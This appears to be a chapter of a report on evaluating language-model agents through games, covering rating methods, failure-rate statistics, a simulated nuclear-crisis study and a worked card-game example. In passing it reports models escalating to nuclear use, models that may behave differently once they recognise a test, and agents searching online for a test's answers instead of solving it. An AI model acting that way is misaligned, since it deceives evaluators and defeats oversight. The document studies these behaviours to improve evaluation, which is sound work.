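The ratings are similar to Bradley-Terry ratings, but they are fitted to chips instead of wins. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the margin, which is the chips one player gains minus the chips the other gains. If one player wins 3 chips from the other, the margin is 6.

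| Model | Rating | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
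| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The ratings reliably sort the models into tiers, but the order of the top models is uncertain. The higher-rated model did better in 41 of the 47 pairs that played each other, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Random sets of twelve games from the 50 gave nearly the same ranking as the full set (median correlation 0.94), so an evaluator with a small budget could use far fewer games.

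Harder games separated the models more. On the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 chips to 5.6. Part of that increase came from higher stakes. With payoffs on a common scale, the gap grew by a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.7.

#### Agreement with games outside the benchmark

The researchers then compared the ranking with results on games that had played no part in it:

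| New games | Rank correlation with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten generated games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six new kinds of game, pooled | 0.95 |
| The same six, taken singly | 0.66 to 0.88 |

Ten models played the six new kinds of game: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.95 means a model typically moves by about one place between the two rankings. At 0.66, it typically moves by two or three places.

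Averaging can explain why the pooled figure is so much higher. Each game's results reflect the models' general strength, luck, and the peculiarities of that game. If the luck and peculiarities are unrelated from game to game, six games that each correlate at about 0.77 should reach about 0.95 when pooled. The single-game figures are more relevant to someone choosing a model for one game.

General ability doesn't fully explain the agreement. After the researchers controlled for scores on LMArena, the general chatbot ranking, the correlation with the six new games was still 0.90, though with only ten models the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. A game's resemblance to the simplified forms of poker used in research also didn't predict how well it reproduced the ranking, which counts against remembered poker knowledge as the explanation.

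Models that range from very weak to very strong tend to produce high correlations, because any game of skill ranks most of them correctly. The researchers make no claim about the order of the top six on the hardest games, which is often the comparison buyers care about. The choice of score also mattered more than the switch to fresh betting games. When the researchers rated the models by wins instead of chips, the two rankings correlated at only 0.77.

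#### Irregular strengths

If a model did well in one game and badly in another with almost the same values on the five measures, its results in the first would be a poor guide to its results in the second. *GENSTRAT* calls this kind of irregularity local jaggedness.

To measure jaggedness, the researchers predict a model's strength in each game from its strength in the other 49, using a smooth function of the five measures. Jaggedness is the spread of the prediction errors after removing the part due to sampling. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and sampling alone would produce 0.16, the jaggedness is √(0.20² − 0.16²), or 0.12. The unit is the standard deviation of a game's payoffs when both players move at random.

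Llama 3.3 70B was the most irregular, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. The leading models from April scored between 0.08 and 0.12, so results from similar games are a better guide to their play. Even so, the smooth function explained only about a third of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-5.4's strength. The measure also depends on which features the researchers chose. Two games can match on all five features and still differ in something that affects how a language model plays, such as how confusing the rulebook is.

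Among models of similar strength, the choice of game may matter almost as much as the choice of model. With Llama 3.3 70B excluded, the variation specific to combinations of model and game was 0.65 times as large as the variation in overall strength, though the interval was wide (0.14 to 1.31). Gemma 4, for instance, did better in games where private information mattered more.

The researchers note that they didn't test cooperative games, games with more than two players, practical tasks, or play over several deals. They also note that the profiles of the September models are less certain because those models met few opponents. The design adds another limit, because the same engine built all the new games and put them into text, so the comparison never changes the game and the harness together.

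### When families of games disagree

He and colleagues found much less agreement when they changed the social situation. Their ratings from hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, correlated at 0.88 with ratings from games about alliances and votes. But the ten models ranked in a different order in each of the other three kinds of games (repeated matrix games, economic games and bluffing games), and the differences were larger than noise in the ratings could explain. In bluffing games, Gemma3-4B came third and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. Most of these models are small, so the best models of late 2026 may show a different pattern.

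Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. In a bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of the offers that gave it less than half the tokens. He and colleagues count this as a weakness, because whoever ends up with more tokens wins. A player that cares only about how many tokens it gets might sensibly accept 40 out of 100 if refusing could leave it with nothing.

They also found a case in which a count of behaviour correlated more strongly with a separate test than overall ratings did. In Chameleon and Spyfall, most players share a secret word or location and must avoid revealing it. How often a model kept the secret correlated at 0.76 and 0.65 with its score on PrivacyLens, which tests whether models recognise when sharing private information is inappropriate. The models' overall ratings correlated with that score at only 0.28. With only ten models, the confidence interval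 for the 0.65 correlation runs from roughly zero to 0.9. Still, leak counts are probably a better first measure than wins for predicting how a model handles secrets.

### New versions and new harnesses

A result can also go out of date when a better model comes out. *Slay the Spire* is a single-player game about building a deck of cards while fighting up a tower. Ou and Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, tested language models on it for the research organisation Epoch AI. Within six months, between spring and October 2026, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the base difficulty.

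Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of runs at the base difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest. GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent at the hardest difficulty, and the other models won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85 percent there. The base difficulty therefore leaves little room to measure further progress, while the hardest still leaves plenty.

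The original game is nearly a decade old, so the models have learned a lot about it. Ou and Chen therefore also used the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs, twice its rate in the original. But that setting is easier than the original's, and top players win about 95 percent of the time. Switching to the sequel multiplied top players' odds of winning by 3.4 and GPT-6 Astra's by 2.6. The model's smaller improvement could reflect a small benefit from knowledge of the older game, but the model clearly doesn't depend on that knowledge.

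Claims about what models can't do also go out of date. Epoch AI also tests models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. In early experiments, scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play, and Epoch AI titled its first analysis *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

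A newer model isn't always stronger at a particular game. Claude Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same rating in *GENSTRAT*. A new harness can change results as much as a new model can, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. When the model or harness changes, an evaluator should replay a fixed sample of games and the positions in which the old agent failed before repeating any earlier claim.

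### People and unfamiliar partners

Good results against other models are weak evidence that an agent will do well against people. People may exploit a weakness that the models share, as in StarCraft, or they may distrust a program, as some of Cicero's opponents may have.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested how agents cope with AI partners they have never met. All the entries ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they differed only in their harnesses, the software that the 25 teams wrote around the model.

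The agents had to find ways to cooperate in five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, or deciding whether to join a strike. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with new places, times and partners, and different numbers of players. In some scenarios, copies of one agent made up most of the group, which tested whether its way of cooperating still worked with a few outsiders present. In others, a single copy joined a group of strangers and had to fit in with their habits.

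Scores averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been fitted too closely to the public scenarios. The hidden scenarios might also have been harder. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by running an untuned agent on both sets, since its score should fall only if the hidden scenarios are harder.

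The scores come from a small 2024 model and are poor evidence about current models. But the drop that participants noticed is a good reason to keep some partners and scenarios out of an agent's development, and to publish separate scores for those and for the ones used in development.

### From failure cases to failure rates

A single verified failure, such as Cicero's message about its girlfriend, shows that an agent can fail in this way but not how often it does.

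A random sample can put an upper limit on the failure rate even if it contains no failures. Suppose an evaluator deals 300 games at random and finds no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is 0.99 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. For other sample sizes with no failures, 3 divided by the number of games is a good approximation of the upper limit.

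An agent with no observed failures could still have a failure rate as high as this limit. At 1 percent, it would fail about 100 times in 10,000 games. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 games would take about 30,000 games without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the reader catches every failure and that the games are independent. If readers catch only 70 percent of failures, the limit rises to about 1.4 percent. If the 300 games are 30 deals played ten times each, and the agent always plays a deal the same way, the evaluator has only 30 separate observations and the limit is about 10 percent. The limit applies only to future games drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover a new harness or an opponent looking for a weakness.

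Failures found by a search don't show how often an agent fails in ordinary play, because the tester chose where to look. Suppose a tester tries 5,000 unusual openings and finds 12 that make the agent blunder. Dividing 12 by 5,000 gives the tester's success rate, and a more skilful tester would get a higher figure from the same agent. It doesn't show how often those 12 openings come up in ordinary games, which might be one game in ten or one in ten million.

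The evaluator can estimate part of the failure rate by measuring how often the dangerous situation arises by itself. Suppose it arises in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary games. The evaluator starts 200 games from that situation, and the agent fails in 50 of them. This weakness then causes failures in about 0.025 percent of ordinary games (0.25 × 0.001). The total failure rate could be higher, since the agent may have other weaknesses. The agent would fail about a quarter of the time against an opponent who can steer every game into that situation.

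### Simulated nuclear crises

Games about war and diplomacy seem more directly relevant to real conduct. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each a value for analysis, up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

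| Wins and losses | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models and GPT-5.2 won 6, but which of the two did better depended on whether the game had a deadline. The samples are tiny, and for each of these models, chance alone would produce a split between the two kinds of game at least this lopsided about 6 percent of the time. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have made the difference.

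GPT-5.2's moves add to the evidence. The highest level it reached in a game had a median of 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A change that large is harder to attribute to chance than a handful of wins.

Close reading also shows that GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, although two of its games (14 percent) reached it. In those games it chose less extreme actions, at 725 and 950 on the escalation scale. The simulation sometimes replaces an action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and it raised both choices to 1,000, which is full nuclear war. None of Claude's games reached that level, but this difference doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.2 was more reckless. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. Both accidents happened on the last turn,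 so they may also have affected who won.

No model chose any of the eight concessions in about 650 choices, a result Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". Because choices within a game depend on each other, we can count each of the 21 games as one observation, in which case up to 13 percent of such games could still contain a concession. If the choices were independent, we could put the rate of concessions below half a percent of choices.

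### Dispositions, roles and recognised tests

Games like these plausibly reveal models' dispositions, because different models behaved differently in the same situation. In one crisis over an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125. Payne also sees parallels with an earlier study of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which an older Gemini model was ruthless and OpenAI's older models were highly cooperative. If such habits last from one version to the next, they are probably more than accidents of a prompt. Real agents also work under assigned roles, goals and deadlines, so behaviour in a role is part of what their users get.

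The opposing view is that the models were playing their assigned parts. The briefing described one side's leader as unpredictable. Payne illustrates Gemini's use of unpredictability with a remark about "my unpredictable reputation", but according to a footnote, the remark came from Claude, playing the unpredictable leader against itself. Claude also justified a nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne counts reasoning about such an opportunity as support for a theory of how rising powers behave, but the wording came from the scenario.

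The role can't explain all of the models' behavior. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns and Claude in 14 percent, but GPT-5.2 never did, although it led both sides in its game against itself. The idea evidently came from the briefing, and the models differed in how readily they adopted it. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline also suggests that evaluators should state the conditions under which a disposition holds, since "restrained when it has time" describes the model in those games much better than "restrained" does.

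A model may also recognise that it is in a test, which could bias the results in either direction. It may behave better than it would in real use if it thinks someone is checking its safety, or launch missiles if it thinks it is only playing a game and nobody can get hurt. In some reasoning traces from the *Civilization V* study described earlier, the model did treat the situation as a game, and a model can also recognise a game without writing that down.

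Even a small difference between how a model behaves in tests it recognises and how it behaves elsewhere can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a model recognises 40 percent of its tests, and breaks promises in 2 percent of the tests it recognises and 10 percent of the rest. The evaluator will measure a rate of 6.8 percent, but the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, will be 10 percent.

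To detect this, the evaluator can keep the decision the same and change what surrounds it. Comparing traces that mention a test with traces that don't isn't enough, since models may be more likely to mention a test in strange or extreme situations. The evaluator can remove the description of the leader's character, swap the models' roles, take out words such as "simulation", or turn the nuclear crisis into a dispute between two companies with the same options and payoffs. A habit that persists through all these changes is more likely to appear outside the game. To find out whether it does, the evaluator has to draw a random sample of records from the agent's real work and label them with the code book used for the games.

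## Reporting scores and failure cases together: a worked example

In this invented evaluation, two language model agents, A and B, play 400 games of a card game with hidden hands. Every game has a fresh deal and a winner, and the agents alternate seats. Two readers then label misreadings in a random sample of 60 losses by each agent. A misreading is a statement in the agent's reply that contradicts the true state of the game, such as a plan that relies on a card it has already played. Finally, another team searches for an opponent that beats A, finds a simple scripted program, and tests that program in 50 fresh games against each agent.

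| Invented results, with 95 percent intervals | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against the other agent | 216 of 400 (54%; 49–59) | 184 of 400 (46%; 41–51) | – |
| Sampled losses with a misreading | 12 of 60 (20%; 12–32) | 3 of 60 (5%; 2–14) | 15 points (3–27) |
| Games lost to the script | 40 of 50 (80%; 67–89) | 23 of 50 (46%; 33–60) | 34 points (15–50) |

The first row doesn't show which agent is stronger. If they were equally good, one or the other would win at least 216 games about 12 percent of the time. It doesn't show that they are equal either, because the interval reaches 59 percent, a lead of about 60 rating points. The evaluator would need about 1,200 games to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 54 percent.

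The second row shows that misreadings are more common in A's losses than in B's. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. That caution is sensible for close scores, but requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test.

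The third row shows that A has a weakness. An opponent who knew A well could do at least as well as the script, so it could probably win at least two thirds of its games. The row is much weaker evidence about B, because the team was looking for ways to beat A. A script designed to beat B might do just as well against it.

### When the score and the cases disagree

A misreads the game more often in its losses than B does, yet wins slightly more games, and both findings can be true. A fifth of A's 184 losses is about 37 games, and winning all of them would have raised its win rate only from 54 to 63 percent. The evaluator still has to find out how much the misreadings matter, starting with whether the record is right.

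#### Recheck the record

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rechecked a test in which agents change flight reservations for simulated customers. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, a general-purpose harness trailed one written for the test by 13 percentage points. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways. It graded 98 percent of the conversations with the specialised harness but only 51 percent with the general one, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu applied the test's own rule to the ungraded conversations, the gap disappeared.

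The transcripts were misleading too. In 68 percent of 2,334 records, the list of the agent's actions included some that the grader had taken while checking the answer. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools but the list contained the complete correct solution, so a reader would have credited the agent with work it hadn't done.

In the card game, the evaluator would check that the prompts described the cards correctly and that the "misread" statements came from the agent. Suppose both checks pass.

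#### Look for the error in wins

The readers now label 60 of A's wins, chosen at random, and find misreadings in 9 of them, or 15 percent. The rate in losses is 5 points higher, but the interval for that difference runs from −9 to +19, so we can't tell from these counts whether misreading is linked to losing. Weighting the two samples by A's wins and losses gives an estimated misreading rate of about 17 percent across all its games.

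Published guidance differs on which transcripts to read. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) tells evaluators to read failed and anomalous runs in particular, which suits its purpose of finding faults in the test. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling from both passes and failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats comparing how often a behaviour appears in passes and in failures as the first step in linking it to the result. It also warns against claiming, without an experiment, that the behaviour causes failure.

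#### Replay with the error corrected

The readers have found 21 misreadings by A, 12 in losses and 9 in wins. The evaluator restores each position and plays it out ten times with the false statement left in and ten times with it corrected. A wins 95 of 210 games with the misreading (45 percent) and 126 of 210 without it (60 percent). The gain is 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 points from resampling whole positions.

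A therefore loses some games to B because of misreading, but not many. Misreading occurs in 17 percent of games and lowers A's win rate in those games by 15 percentage points, so correcting it would raise A's overall win rate by about 2.6 points.

A misreads the state in 35 of the 50 games against the script, because the script keeps making plays that A tends to lose track of. When the harness adds a correct summary of the cards to every prompt, the script wins only 24 of 50 new games, down from 40. Its win rate falls by 32 percentage points, which implies that misreadings had lowered A's win rate by about 46 points in the games where they occurred (32 ÷ 0.7). The script exploits these errors, while B usually does not.

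#### Report both

The report should give the 54 percent without adjusting it for the misreadings, and it should include the misreadings even though A came out ahead. The score describes A as it played. The replays estimate what would change if someone fixed the error, so they belong beside the score under their own heading. If the first step had turned up faulty records, the report would need to give the results both as recorded and as corrected, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun do in their audit.

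### Which agent to use

Suppose the agent will face a varied field of opponents who know nothing about it, each about as strong as B. If the ratings hold, A will win about 54 percent of its games and B about 50. Against the script, A wins 20 percent and B wins 54. If a share *q* of the opponents use the script, A's advantage over B in percentage points is

4 × (1 − *q*) − 34 × *q*,

which is zero when *q* is 4/38, or about 10.5 percent. A is the better choice if fewer than one opponent in ten knows the trick, and B is better if more do. The true break-even point is uncertain because A's lead is. If A's true win rate against B were 59 percent, the break-even share would be about 21 percent, and if it were 50 percent or less, A would have no advantage at any share.

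Cycles like those described earlier could also upset this calculation, so the evaluator should confirm it with matches against the field.

An opponent who can study A can save its games, notice the misreadings and work out how to cause more, even without knowing the script in advance. Against such an opponent, B is the better choice on present evidence, but before choosing it the evaluator should search for B's weaknesses with the same budget used for A.

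The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends choosing the statistic to fit the purpose, using averages to describe typical performance and worst cases to assess risk.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split on the flight-reservation test. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, solved about the same share of tasks on all five attempts. But simulated customers who pushed for exceptions talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini. An airline whose customers often push for exceptions could choose the wrong model if it compared only the shares of tasks solved.

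### Writing the conclusions

The invented results support the sentences on the left but not the ones on the right.

| A careful report would say | It would not say |
|---|---|
| "A won 54 percent of 400 games against B (95 percent interval, 49 to 59). A may be slightly stronger, but they could be equal." | "A is the stronger agent", or "A and B are equally strong" |
| "Misreadings occurred in about 17 percent of A's games. Correcting them raised its chance of winning from those positions by about 15 points." | "Misreading causes a fifth of A's losses" |
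| "We searched for an opponent that beats A and found a program that won 40 of 50 fresh games." | "A usually loses to unfamiliar opponents" |
| "The same program won 23 of 50 games against B. We did not search for an opponent that beats B." | "B is hard to exploit" |

Misreading occurred in 12 of A's 60 losses (20 percent), but it did not cause all 12, because A would have lost some of those games anyway. In the replays, A lost 55 percent of games with the misreading and 40 percent without it. The misreading therefore caused at least 15 of every 55 losses in which it occurred. Before allowing for sampling error, this puts its share of all A's losses between about 5 and 20 percent.

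Quoting one misreading in full will help readers understand the label. Dubois and colleagues advise using such examples only to communicate findings, not to reach conclusions. That advice is right for claims about rates and causes, but too strict for a claim that something can happen, which needs only one verified case. For Kirgis and colleagues, the burden of proof depends on the claim. A few confirmed incidents may be enough to establish a safety problem, while an estimate of cause and effect requires the evaluator to control both false alarms and missed cases.

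They also answer the objection that the money for reading transcripts would be better spent on more test runs, arguing that reading a few logs closely reveals more. In this example, the better choice depends on the question. Another 800 games would help more than any amount of reading to settle whether A is stronger than B. But B rarely exploits A's misreadings, so those games would probably not have shown how badly A can lose.

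### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Commonest wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is stronger on average | Enough games against a named field, with balanced seats and an interval for the difference | A lead over one opponent is a lead over all of them |
| It plays nearly perfectly | Decisions scored by a strong engine or solver, plus a search for weaknesses that can find planted flaws | The top agent in the table must be close to perfect |
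| It has a known weakness | An opponent or type of position that beats it in fresh games | An agent that nobody has attacked has no weakness |
| It fails in this way this often | A random sample of all its games, a tested code book and a stated denominator | The rate among losses, or among cases found by a search, is the rate in ordinary play |
| It would behave this way elsewhere | A random sample of records from the other setting, labelled with the same code book | Conduct in a game is a fixed trait of the model |

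Checking a test for faulty tasks can change its scores. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the flight-reservation test. After they removed these, the share of tasks a model solved on all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

Those figures imply that the models averaged only about 1.6 percent on the 25 removed tasks. Broken tasks would produce a score that low, but so would very hard ones. The team had started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. The evidence for the correction is therefore the team's manual check of each task. An evaluator who drops games after reading them should publish the reason for each removal.

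### What to publish

To let others repeat the reading, the evaluator of A and B should release:

- The dated plan, any departures from it, and a count of runs left out of the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks about unreported runs because selective reporting can make a model look better than it is.
- The exact models, reasoning settings, prompts and harness code, with the version of the program that scored the games. When Liu rescored 800 old conversations from a related test with a newer version of its grader, 77 results changed, some in each direction.
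- The raw replies, and a label on every recorded action showing whether the agent, the harness or another player produced it.
- The result of every game, including how it ended and whether the scoring program ran normally.
- The code book, the rule and random seed used to draw the samples, and each reader's labels from before they discussed disagreements. If a model did any of the labelling, its prompts and replies belong here too.
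- The replay positions, the edits made to them and all the results.
- The script, the number of opponents the team tried, and the games it used to choose among them.
- A file of known errors, stored with the data so that people who download the transcripts also get the corrections.

#### Openness and contamination

Liu's audit strongly supports releasing all this, because it used only published files and ran no agents. The leaderboard's own team, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that automated log analysis exposed a data leak in one harness, whose results they then excluded. They released logs containing 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Published logs help only if somebody checks them, and Liu later found errors in these that the team had missed.

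If evaluators publish the games, later models may train on them, or agents may look them up. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for a test's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. Evaluators can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether a model has trained on the file. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada points out that developers can use released questions to generate similar training data. It concludes that only withholding a large part of a test reduces the risk substantially.

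This is easier with card games than with question-and-answer tests, because a program can deal new hands with almost no effort. Releasing the 400 games therefore gives away little, provided that future tests use fresh deals. The replay positions and the script are harder to replace. A developer could train an agent to handle both without fixing its tendency to misread the game, and opponents could use the script against anyone who has deployed A.

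One compromise is to publish the games now and hold back the script and half the replay positions. The evaluator can first publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and then release the files when the test is retired. Until then, other people can't check the claim about the script themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, suggests that evaluators give sensitive details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. A's developer should also receive the script, which it needs to fix the weakness.
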